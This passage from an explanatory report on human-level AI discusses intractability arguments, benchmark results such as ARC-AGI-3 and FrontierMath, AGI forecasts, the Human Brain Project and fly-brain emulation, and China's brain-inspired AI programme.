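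Human behaviour also has much structure that a learner can exploit. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and photographs contain edges that form objects. A learning method's inductive bias is its built-in preference for some patterns over others. The network that succeeded on ImageNet was convolutional, meaning that it detects the same small features everywhere in an image, and this bias suits photographs. No bias suits every possible distribution, but one may suit human behaviour. Guerzhoy does not claim that anyone has found such a bias or ever will.

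His objection also undermines the argument that the real task must be harder than the idealised one. The idealised task is easier because the engineer has perfect data, but harder because the engineer must cope with any distribution, and nobody has shown that the first effect outweighs the second.

Van Rooij and colleagues do limit themselves to distributions that a computer can sample efficiently, and Guerzhoy reads them as attaching importance to this restriction. Human behaviour would meet it if thinking is an efficient computation. But so would the output of a cryptographic hash function, which is designed so that nobody can work out the input from the output. The restriction therefore still allows the kind of distribution that makes learning infeasible.

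One could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes such cases, since a person with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, including a hash function. Guerzhoy replies that learning becomes much easier if the data include the written steps, and that the task is no longer interesting if they are removed. Neither programs nor people can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key. Most algorithms that people carry out by hand also exist as computer code, from which a program could learn them directly.

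The theorem's low standard also makes it difficult to apply to existing systems. Van Rooij and colleagues write that these systems fail to match human behaviour even slightly better than chance, but a language model choosing the next word from tens of thousands of candidates agrees with the human writer far more often than a random choice would. The theorem is compatible with this because it concerns what happens as *n* grows without limit, and it allows success in simple situations. However, it gives no value of *n* at which the task becomes infeasible, so it cannot show that the situations people face lie beyond that point.

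Guerzhoy's reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original proof. The reply does not refute van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion that anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable needs a feasible procedure that is certain to find it, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved it inevitable. This matters little for forecasts, since they give probabilities and engineers often succeed with methods that carry no guarantee.

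### If creating a mind were intractable

The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that creating human-level cognition is intractable, whether or not it is learned from data. Evolution created human-level cognition, which counts against this claim. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, uses this fact to make an argument about P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Proofs of intractability usually depend on this conjecture or a related one. Most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

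If a physical process on Earth produced beings with human-level language, and producing such beings is intractable, then our evolution was an exponentially unlikely accident. Someone could accept that, but Guerzhoy thinks it easier to doubt the conjecture that producing them is intractable.

This argument does not apply to the narrower claim about learning from records of behaviour, because evolution did not use such records. It also gives engineers little reason for optimism, because a process can be tractable in the mathematical sense and still need far more computing power than anyone has, as repeating evolution on a computer would.

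Human thinking is probably tractable. Cognitive scientists generally assume that people can only have abilities that run in a realistic time on limited resources, which *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* calls the Tractable Cognition thesis. Van Rooij and colleagues allow for this, since their theorem concerns the difficulty of finding the program, which could still be easy to run.

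### Doubts that do not depend on a proof

Many other sceptics of language models also make claims about learning, even when their claims seem stronger. Guerzhoy sorts their arguments by whether they imply that human-level language is impossible to compute, too slow to compute, impossible for a network to represent, infeasible to learn, or not a computation at all. LeCun, for example, argues that intelligence requires an internal model of how the world works and that language models lack one. Mathematical results suggest that a large enough network could represent such a model, so the dispute is about whether a network can learn it from text. Neither side has a proof, so the evidence has to come from what systems learn in practice.

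In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research. Its panel of 24 experienced researchers drew partly on a survey with 475 respondents. As van der Weij notes in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76% of the respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling current approaches would achieve AGI. About 67% of all respondents worked in universities and 19% in companies.

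The survey asked only whether scaling current AI approaches would lead to AGI. Those approaches include more than language models, though The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presents the answers as a verdict on language models alone. Someone who expected a new kind of memory to produce AGI by 2030 could also have answered "very unlikely", because the question did not cover other routes to AGI. Many respondents did expect another approach to contribute. The Decoder reports that 60% thought at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking would be symbolic, meaning that they manipulate explicit facts and rules.

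The answers have also become harder to interpret, because developers now combine larger models with training by trial and reward, external memory and software tools. People can reasonably disagree about whether this is still "scaling current approaches".

The panel's reasons for doubt are more useful than the percentage because later systems can be checked against those reasons. The researchers wrote that AI systems plan poorly over long periods, cannot learn continuously, and lack the structured memory of past events that people have. They also found gaps in causal reasoning and in dealing with the physical world.

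Reliability is closely related to planning. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred-step task only 37% of the time if it does not correct its errors. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the preview of Claude Mythos a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% reliability, but only about three hours at 80%. At 99%, the horizon would presumably be shorter still.

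Sceptics also argue that AI generalises badly, doing well on material that resembles its training data and failing elsewhere. Van Rooij and colleagues cite studies in which systems that had seemed human-like failed stricter tests, including one on less common features of language. Those studies date from 2023 and tested models that developers have long since replaced. Newer benchmarks can check the underlying prediction that careful tests of unfamiliar material will keep exposing the same weakness.

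### Tests built to resist language models

The best known of these benchmarks are the ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet created and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs. In the first two versions, a system is given a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising answers should not help. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, uses harder puzzles that often require several rules at once. The first version no longer distinguishes between the best models. According to the foundation, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on it and Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% in 2026.

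ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small interactive environments, like simple video games without instructions. People can solve all of them. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported that the best AI score at the test's release in March was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. It later reported that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July and that GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard software.

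This is a serious problem for the general claim that language models cannot cope with unfamiliar situations. Astra achieved its near-perfect score with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, so part of what had looked like a limit on the model was a limit on what it could remember from one step to the next. Engineers could ease that limit from outside the model. The model still lacked what the AAAI panel meant by continual learning, which is learning permanently from what it has done.

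The hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, Tier 4, consists of research-level mathematics problems that may take specialists a long time and whose final answers a computer can check. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best system solved about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best systems.

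The two scores come from slightly different sets of problems. The first used the original 50. Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and its corrected *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) kept 43 in the top tier. The errors may have lowered the early scores somewhat, but they cannot explain a rise from about one problem in twenty to all of them.

A system can score near the maximum on both tests without being human-level. Test designers choose measurable abilities that current machines lack, and machines that acquire them may still lack others. FrontierMath poses precise questions with checkable answers, but much of a mathematician's work is deciding which questions are worth asking. ARC-AGI-3 environments are unfamiliar but small, and the system soon finds out whether it has succeeded. Neither test involves working with colleagues for months or using a body. The ARC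 Prize Foundation says it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

Still, these results should change the views of anyone who took the theorem as a guide to the near future. Van Rooij and colleagues wrote that performance could not scale up and that rigorous testing would keep exposing AI systems as decoys. On two tests designed to be hard for AI, scores have since risen from near zero to saturation on one and well over half on the other. Doubts about continual learning and physical skill have held up better, partly because these benchmarks do not measure those abilities.

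### Current forecasts and what they are forecasting

Forecasters disagree widely about when human-level AI will arrive, and they also define it differently. The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions with different criteria. To count as "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a short Turing test (in which judges try to tell it from a person by conversation), do well on reading puzzles and school mathematics, and learn an old video game. To count as the "first general AI system", it must also pass a longer and tougher Turing test, show expert knowledge, write programs, and be able to assemble a complicated model car with robotic hands.

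| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system", including robotics | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

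Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. AI Futures forecasts a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder, which concerns one occupation and so can arrive long before AI that does every other job. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that the length of coding task AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Starting from 16 hours in the spring of 2026, AI would be able to complete tasks that take a working month (about 170 hours) by the middle of 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in the second half of 2028. This is a simple extrapolation for tasks AI completes successfully half the time, and METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. But it shows why people who follow software closely tend to expect rapid change.

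These figures give a rough idea of how much the definitions matter. On Metaculus, the forecast for the harder question is about four years later than for the easier one. In the December 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, the forecast for "every occupation" (2098) was 56 years later than for "every task" (2042). When the Forecasting Research Institute gave experts and superforecasters the same definition, their medians were only three years apart.

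Different definitions cannot explain the whole gap between the two forecasts. Metaculus forecasters expect a system with robotic skill in 2032, while the institute's experts expect AI that masters mainly non-physical work about eighteen years later. The institute's definition is stricter in most respects, but it does not require physical tasks like assembling a model car. Some of the gap must therefore reflect real disagreement about the pace of progress, or differences in who chose to answer.

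Asking forecasters about the same concrete event in the next year or two can show whether they disagree about AI or only define AGI differently. If they agree about that event but differ over AGI, they are probably using different definitions. Otherwise they disagree about AI, and they will soon find out who was right.

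## Europe's Human Brain Project and the attempt to simulate a brain

Engineers could try to copy a brain instead of training a program on data about people. In principle they could measure its cells and connections and simulate them on a computer without understanding why the brain works. In 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, said he could do this for the human brain within ten years. The European Union later put €406 million into his Human Brain Project, which ended in 2023 without a simulated brain.

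### From a promise to a programme

Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to build detailed computer models of rodent brain tissue. On July 22, 2009, he told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that he would simulate the human brain. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, and he promised to send a hologram to talk to the audience, as *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) reports. That November, Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced that his team had simulated a cat's brain, and Markram challenged the claim in an open letter, according to Scientific American. IBM's program had about as many neurons as a cat's cortex, but they were very simple units, and Markram argued that matching the number of neurons did not make the program a brain. By that standard, simulating a human brain would require much more than a computer big enough for 86 billion units.

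On January 23, 2013, the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project as one of two research programmes that would each receive about a billion euros. National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* described many neuroscientists as in an uproar over the idea. Markram was still saying that he could reconstruct and simulate the human brain, cell by cell, within a decade. The project's official goal was so much looser that the project could hardly fail to meet it. A 2012 summary, which the project repeated when it closed, gave the goal as laying the technical foundation for a new kind of computer-based brain research and encouraging work on new treatments and brain-like computers. In Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who took no part in the project, doubts that it would have won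 the money without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal".

The project was in trouble within a year. In 2014 Markram and the other two members of its executive committee cut much of the research on cognitive neuroscience, which studies how brains produce abilities like memory and attention, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a letter urging the Commission to reconsider the project's purpose before the next round of funding. They said the project was poorly managed and had partly strayed from its scientific course. A committee of independent specialists then recommended setting clearer goals and restoring cognitive neuroscience, and in February 2015 the project's board voted to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger one. Markram attributed the dispute to some neuroscientists who "were not ready to be united under a single vision". The senior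 management changed several more times between 2016 and 2020.

The project received €607 million of the promised €1 billion, including €406 million from the EU. Its researchers built an atlas of about 200 brain regions and identified six regions of the prefrontal cortex that nobody had described before. They used an algorithm to generate a model of about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses in part of the hippocampus, an area important for memory. Eleven French hospitals recruited 356 people for a trial of whether models based on patients' brain scans can help surgeons find where epileptic seizures start. The project also left behind EBRAINS, an online platform with data and simulation tools. The Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* reports more than 3,000 publications and 92 patent filings.

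Whether this amounts to success depends on which goal is used to judge it. The project announced at its close that it had delivered, and EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* says that outside reviewers praised its atlases, simulation platforms and neuromorphic computing. EBRAINS, the project's successor, had reason to emphasise the praise. Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist who took part, told Nature, in an article that Scientific American reprinted, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a physicist who left after signing the 2014 letter, said that he would have expected a conceptual breakthrough from a ten-year project but that there had been none.

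### What simulating a brain requires

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it reproduces a system's outputs, and an emulation only if it does so through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer convincingly. Asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it had none. Markram promised an emulation in this sense. Building one takes five steps:

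1. Map the wiring. Researchers preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. For the first version of one fruit fly map this took 33 person-years, according to Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*.
2. Measure the properties of each cell and synapse, such as how easily a neuron fires and whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next cell, how strongly and with what delay. Electron microscope images contain little of this information, so much of it has to come from living animals or from chemical labels.
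3. Choose equations for how the activity of each neuron changes over time.
4. Add rules for how experience changes the synapses.
5. Test the model against recordings that nobody used to build it. Then connect it to a body, real or simulated, and check whether it behaves like the animal, including when someone silences or stimulates particular neurons.

In the third step, the simplest common choice is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron. Its voltage *V* follows the equation:

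τ × d*V*/d*t* = *V*₀ − *V* + *I*

Left alone, the voltage drifts back to its resting value *V*₀ at a speed set by τ. Incoming spikes change the input *I*, and if *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. In the simplest whole-brain models, a spike in neuron *j* changes the input to neuron *i* by:

*g* × *s*ⱼ × *A*ᵢⱼ

Only *A*ᵢⱼ, the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, comes directly from the wiring map. The sign *s*ⱼ is +1 if neuron *j* excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them, and software predicts it from the images. Modellers find the constant *g* by trial and error and use the same value for every synapse. They also give every neuron the same threshold and τ, although real neurons differ.

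The lack of measurements to put into the model is now a much bigger obstacle to simulating a brain than computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which a single advanced chip can supply, and one to two terabytes of memory, several times what such a chip holds. If the requirements per neuron are the same, a human brain would need between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which the largest supercomputers can already perform, and 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory.

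### Blue Brain's piece of cortex

In 2015 Markram's team published a reconstruction of about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's sensory cortex, with roughly 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The team estimated the wiring rather than tracing it. It recorded the shapes and electrical behaviour of a sample of cells, sorted them into 207 types, and filled the volume with copies in realistic proportions. An algorithm then placed synapses where the branches of two cells came close together and removed some until the numbers matched known averages.

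The simulated tissue reproduced several experimental results that the team had not used to tune it. For example, its activity switched between synchronised and unsynchronised patterns as the simulated calcium level changed. This was an achievement because it showed that scattered measurements could be combined into one working model.

However, the model could not show that the tissue was doing anything a rat needs, because it had no body or sense organs and so no behaviour to compare with an animal's. It also lacked long-term learning, and because its wiring came from averages, it could not contain anything a particular rat had learned. Even realistic activity was weak evidence that the details were right. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) point out in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* that the best available wiring data still leave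 such models underconstrained, meaning that many different settings fit the evidence. The human brain has almost three million times as many neurons as this piece of cortex.

### How much of any brain has been mapped

The first connectome, the roundworm's, took 15 years of tracing by hand and appeared in 1986. The first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain followed in 2024. The fly's brain turned out to have about 140,000 neurons, well above the older figure of 100,000. For mammals, researchers have mapped only small samples at the level of single synapses:

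| Animal | Neurons | Largest map | What the map contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Whole nervous system (1986) | About 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 electrical ones |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain (2024) | About 50 million synapses |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 0.2% of the brain (2025) | About 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses |
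| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain (2024) | About 16,000 cells, 104 of them fully checked |

The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's and, if each human neuron has up to 10,000 synapses, up to 17 million times as many synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the worm to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. The actual cost today would be higher, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images of a human brain would also fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

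These costs may keep falling, since software does more of the tracing each year and dead tissue can be mapped slowly. Recording activity is harder to scale up because the animal has to stay alive. The best recordings cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain, half of the worm's nervous system and about 1% of the neurons in a mouse's brain. Most are too slow to detect individual spikes. Researchers may therefore one day have a complete wiring map of a human brain without being able to measure what most of its cells do.

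### Why the wiring is not enough

Biologists have had a map of the neural connections in the worm C. elegans for forty years, but they still cannot emulate the animal. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has built a simulated worm that crawls, but it does not yet follow smells, seek its preferred temperature or learn as a real worm does.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured directly how well the worm's wiring predicts the signals between its neurons. They immobilised 113 worms, activated neurons in the head one at a time with light, and recorded how the others responded. The experiments covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Many pairs with a direct connection in the wiring map did not pass signals reliably, while some pairs without a direct connection did.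 A model based on the wiring predicted the size of the responses less accurately than assuming the average response for every pair. Adjusting the strength and sign of every connection to fit the measurements improved the model, but the agreement was still poor.

This is partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to other cells without crossing a synapse, and a wiring map cannot show these signals. In mutant worms that lack much of this signalling, the wiring model did somewhat better. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, list other gaps. A connectome does not determine how excitable each neuron is or how the animal's state changes its circuits, and it usually leaves out glia, the non-neuronal cells that help regulate synapses. It also records only one animal at one moment.

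A wiring map is much more useful when researchers know what a circuit is for. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. The wiring, together with the assumption that cells of the same type behave alike, reduced the unknown values from over a million to 734. The team then trained 50 versions of the model to detect motion in videos, without recordings of neural activity. Together, they correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to brightening or to darkening, and identified the cells that detect the direction of motion. Versions predicted direction poorly if they had the right wiring but random values for the unknowns, or if they were trained with only the average wiring between cell types.

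Even then, the same wiring and training could lead to contradictory answers. One type of cell that responds to upward motion in real flies did so in some versions of the model, but in others it responded to downward motion or to no particular direction. The correct versions were the best at the task by a small margin, with an average error of 5.297 against 5.316 for those that had the direction backwards. An experiment on a living fly could settle which versions were right, but simulating a human brain would raise a vast number of such questions. The method also depends on knowing what a circuit does, which nobody knows for most of the human brain.

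### The simulated flies of 2026

Philip Shiu and colleagues showed in 2024 that a crude model of the whole fly brain, which treated all neurons as identical and used one constant for every synapse, could predict which neurons drive feeding and grooming. Experiments on living flies confirmed most of the predictions. In March 2026 Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, announced that it had connected this model to a simulated body that walked, groomed and fed. The company's co-founder called the result the first whole-brain emulation with a body to produce several behaviours.

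That claim went too far. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reports that the company used the published brain model and had not released the part that connected it to the body. Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) explains that a few neurons leaving the brain controlled turning, speed and feeding. The map did not include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so ready-made movement patterns replaced the motor neurons. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* notes that the model also could not form long-term memories.

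Maps that include the nerve cord have since become available. Programmers soon had virtual flies playing Doom and other video games after the release of a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons, as Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported in September. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most were not what they seemed. A fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned one track and hardly used what it saw. In other demonstrations, programmers had trained so much software on top of the connectome that the wiring no longer mattered.

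*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, an October 2026 preprint by Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, is more convincing. The researchers put a simulation of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, with 172,433 neurons, into a simulated body without training the network or tuning its settings. Smells activated the fly's sensory neurons, and its motor neurons moved its legs. Twenty simulated flies had to find 32 odour sources among obstacles, and on average they reached 95% of them. When the researchers shuffled the connections but kept the number and type that each neuron had, the flies reached only 18%. When they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off, the flies reached 2%. Finding the odours therefore depended on both the fly's actual wiring and continuous feedback from its senses.

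The researchers tested the simulation on 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew, and only seven worked as they do in a real fly. The signal for an escape jump stopped just short of the motor neuron, because real flies have an electrical synapse there that the map leaves out. A smell activated 68% of the cells in the fly's memory centre, compared with 5% to 10% in a real fly, and the activity continued after the smell had gone. The team had to weaken one class of synapse to fix this. Stimulating a steering neuron made the simulated fly turn the opposite way from a real one. The walking movement came from a rule that the researchers wrote, which did not allow the fly to walk backwards.

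These results suggest that a fly's wiring determines more of its behaviour than one would expect from the worm experiments. It is less clear that this holds for people. Mineault explains that flies' brains are very similar to one another and that much of their behaviour is built into the wiring, whereas the mammalian cortex depends more on learning. Much of an adult human's intelligence therefore probably lies in the strengths of synapses, which can be estimated only roughly by counting synapses.

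### Goal, schedule or management

The schedule was impossible from the start, however well the project was managed. In 2013 the roundworm was the only animal whose connectome had been fully mapped. Even at $100 per neuron, which was less than anyone could achieve at the time, the full billion euros would have mapped only about 0.01% of a human brain.

Bad management lost the project laboratories, time and goodwill, and probably explains why so much of its work remained in separate pieces. But its worst mistake was the scientific one of aiming for the human brain before anyone had emulated a simpler one. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting complete data on the worm, the zebrafish larva and the fly to find out which biological details matter, while also developing cheaper mapping and other technology for mammals. They expect tested emulations of small animals to guide and justify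 the large investments that mammals would need. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so progress could speed up if governments or companies invested in it.

The Human Brain Project never had the data to try emulating a human brain, so it didn't test whether emulation is possible in principle. Its failure is almost no evidence against human-level AI, or even against emulation in the long run. But the failure suggests that emulation is unlikely to be the first route to human-level AI, given how much faster other kinds of AI have improved.

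Eon Systems now plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. The mapping projects under way aim to cover ten cubic millimetres, or 2% to 3% of a mouse's brain. Unless mapping becomes much faster, the company will have to infer most of the wiring from averages, as Blue Brain did.

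## China's brain-inspired AI programme and the 2020 American assessment of it

Simulating a whole brain is the most demanding way to learn from one. Engineers could instead find the principles that make brains efficient and build them into machines. In 2016 a group of leading Chinese scientists proposed doing this as a national programme. They included Mu-ming Poo (Pu Muming in standard Chinese romanisation), the director of the Institute of Neuroscience in Shanghai, and Zeng Yi and Tan Tieniu, AI researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

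Hannas and colleagues assessed the programme in a 2020 study, using state plans, scientific papers, an expert's appraisal and a survey of Chinese scientists. Some of the predictions they collected were for dates that have now passed.

### The argument for copying the brain's design

In January 2016 Zeng, Tan and Liu Chenglin wrote that brain-inspired machines would "eventually reach and go beyond human-level intelligence". Poo and others developed the argument later that year. They objected that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, produced programs that could not easily apply what they had learned from one task to another. It also needed people to label huge numbers of examples, and it was expensive.

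*类脑计算芯片与类脑智能机器人发展现状与思考* (2016), an article in the academy's bulletin on brain-inspired chips and robots, gave two examples of the resources AI programs used. Google's researchers had needed more than ten thousand processors and several days to teach a program to recognise cats' faces. The Go program AlphaGo used nearly $3,000 worth of electricity in an average game, whereas a human player's brain uses only about a tenth of a kilowatt-hour in five hours.

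The proposed remedy was to find out how the brain's circuits work, describe this mathematically and build it into networks and chips. In a November 2016 paper in the journal *Neuron*, Poo and colleagues listed features worth copying, including the variety of neurons, the layers of the cortex, the connections that carry signals backwards as well as forwards, the timing of spikes, and the rules by which short-term memories become long-term ones. They also proposed research on neuromorphic chips. The scientists expected such systems to show "stronger intelligence with less training data". Poo told the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2018) that a few basic concepts from neuroscience had already made machine learning much more powerful.

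The brain shows that such efficiency is possible, but not which of its features produce it. Poo and colleagues admitted to an "enormous gap" in knowledge at the mesoscopic scale, between whole brain regions and single synapses, where neurons of particular types form circuits. They hoped to map these circuits and their activity within two decades. In 2019 Poo compared brain science to physics at the beginning of the twentieth century. If the principles were still so obscure, engineers could not yet build them into machines, and most of the benefit to AI would not come until the 2030s.

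Language models have since overcome much of this narrowness, and a single model can translate, write programs and answer questions about law. Developers achieved this with far more data and computing power than the programs of 2016 used, so the complaint about computing demands applies even more strongly today. The complaint about data needs some revision, because most of a language model's training uses unlabelled text, with the next word serving as the correct answer. AI has gained most of its newer abilities without the brain-inspired methods that Poo and colleagues called "essential" to stronger AI, though the brain still learns from far fewer examples and continues to learn throughout life.

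### The plan, the money and the institutes

The government adopted the scientists' scheme in its science and technology plan of July 2016, under the slogan "one body, two wings". The body is research into how the brain produces cognition. One wing is the diagnosis and treatment of brain disease, and the other is brain-inspired computing and brain-computer interfaces. The Society for Neuroscience's *Q&A* on the project, from spring 2016, gives the same three objectives and calls the neural basis of cognition the "central pillar". AI was one part of a programme that was mainly about neuroscience.

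The Chinese Academy of Sciences already had a smaller project. In 2012 it set aside 600 million yuan ($84 million) for ten years of brain mapping, and in 2015 it added brain-inspired AI. Its leaders wrote that they wanted to know how particular types of neurons in different regions work together, not to describe every connection and the electrical activity of every cell. This was much less than Markram had promised in Europe.

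The national effort, the China Brain Project, took far longer to start. The government approved it in March 2016 as a 15-year project to run until 2030. When Poo discussed its timeline in Scientific American's *Q&A* that year, it did not yet have a specific budget. According to Lu, in *China Brain Project*, it began only in September 2021, after six years of preparation. The first phase funded 59 projects with about 3.2 billion yuan, or roughly $500 million, somewhat less than the €607 million that the Human Brain Project received. Only part of this was for AI. Brain-inspired computing and brain-computer interfaces together made up one of five research areas, alongside the principles of cognition, disorders that impair it, the brain development of children and adolescents, and technical platforms.

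The project had still not begun when Hannas and colleagues published their assessment in September 2020, four years after its approval. Universities, the academy and local governments had moved faster. The study identified 30 institutes that worked mainly on brain-inspired AI, brain mapping or brain-computer interfaces. The Chinese Institute for Brain Research in Beijing, which opened in 2018, expected to spend 400 million yuan ($56 million) a year at full capacity. An institute in Suzhou had 450 million yuan ($63 million) over five years to map mammalian brains in fine detail. The technology companies Baidu and iFlytek helped found a national laboratory in Hefei, as did Microsoft's Asian research arm.

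The largest sums went to an "innovation park" that Poo's centre set up in 2018. It had a budget of $1.5 billion, and Shanghai's science committee announced a second phase of $2.85 billion to run until the end of 2022. Together, these sums are almost nine times the funding for the first phase of the national project. However, the park was meant to develop brain-inspired technology and bring it to market, so the money may not all have been for research. Hannas and Chang, in *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, describe the $1.5 billion as a budget for brain-inspired AI research, which is a stronger claim than the 2020 study made.

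Individual scientists received much less. The main source of money for most Chinese researchers in the field is the National Natural Science Foundation. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) lists 31 of its grants for brain-inspired AI in 2018, worth $2.5 million in total, and 19 in 2019, worth $2.0 million. The average was about $90,000 per grant, while a single grant for a brain-mapping system in Wuhan was worth $10.2 million. The list is incomplete, and local authorities often add to such grants, so these figures give only a rough idea of proportions. Nobody outside the government can work out how much China spent on brain-inspired AI in total, because the published records mix it with neuroscience and ordinary AI.

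### How the 2020 study judged the programme

The state plans were good evidence of what officials wanted. The July 2016 plan listed brain science and brain-inspired research fourth among its major projects and did not list AI as a separate project. The 2017 AI development plan used the word "brain" 27 times. Hannas and colleagues concluded that China had begun to combine brain science with computing before it made AI a priority.

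One of their statistics does not support this conclusion. The 30 brain institutes opened in 2013 on average, and the new AI colleges and institutes in 2017. But the AI records covered only 2015 to 2019, so the average opening year had to fall within that period, no matter how many AI laboratories China had before. The researchers relied on the comparison, although they called it imperfect.

To check whether scientists were doing the work the plans described, the researchers searched a database of Chinese journals. The first search returned about 22,000 documents on brain-inspired AI, brain mapping and brain-computer interfaces. They removed papers that only touched on these subjects and checked the rest by hand. This left 561 papers on brain-inspired AI from 2010 to 2019. The number per year rose from 8 in 2010 to 58 in 2015, jumped to 102 in 2016 and reached 112 in 2019.

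The researchers then took 2,191 keywords from these papers and assigned each one, where they could, to one of ten goals, such as continual learning, memory for past events, planning and neuromorphic computing. They could classify 352 of the papers and discarded the other 209. Every goal had some papers, which they took as evidence that China was working on the hard problems or at least appreciated them. Keywords indicate only what a paper is about, so the figures do not measure progress. The researchers also had no comparable count for another country, so they could not tell whether China was ahead, behind or typical.

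Some of the 2016 jump probably came from scientists relabelling their work, since they had good reason to use the term "brain-inspired" once the government had made it a priority. In the same database, papers on brain mapping fell from 105 in 2016 to 79 in 2019, and the researchers explain that such work had become harder to separate from brain-inspired AI. On the other hand, the search left out everything Chinese scientists had published in English, which may include much of their best work.

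Jennifer Wang, a computational neuroscientist who co-wrote the study, wrote that the more provincial institutes had been happy to take the extra money in 2016 and carry on with their existing research, which is more direct evidence of relabelling. At least 14 of the 30 institutes were outside Beijing and Shanghai, so the money probably funded less new research than the number of institutes suggests. Wang also found a core of scientists, including the leaders of several new institutes in the two cities, who wanted to derive general methods of computing from brain data and had kept up the work since 2016.

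Christof Koch, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute in the United States who read a draft of the study, said that the academy's brain-mapping project had "netted only modest new scientific insights", citing the lack of papers in leading journals. By then the project had run for eight of its ten years. Eight months earlier, Poo had told a journalist that China had already achieved remarkable results in mapping the brains of animals from fruit flies to macaques (Qian, 2019, *China Is Set to Lead Global Teamwork on Brain Science, Academician Says*). Koch is a more independent judge than Poo, but his remark applied only to this project. Hannas and Chang note that the Allen Institute's chief scientist has praised the work of the mapping institute in Suzhou.

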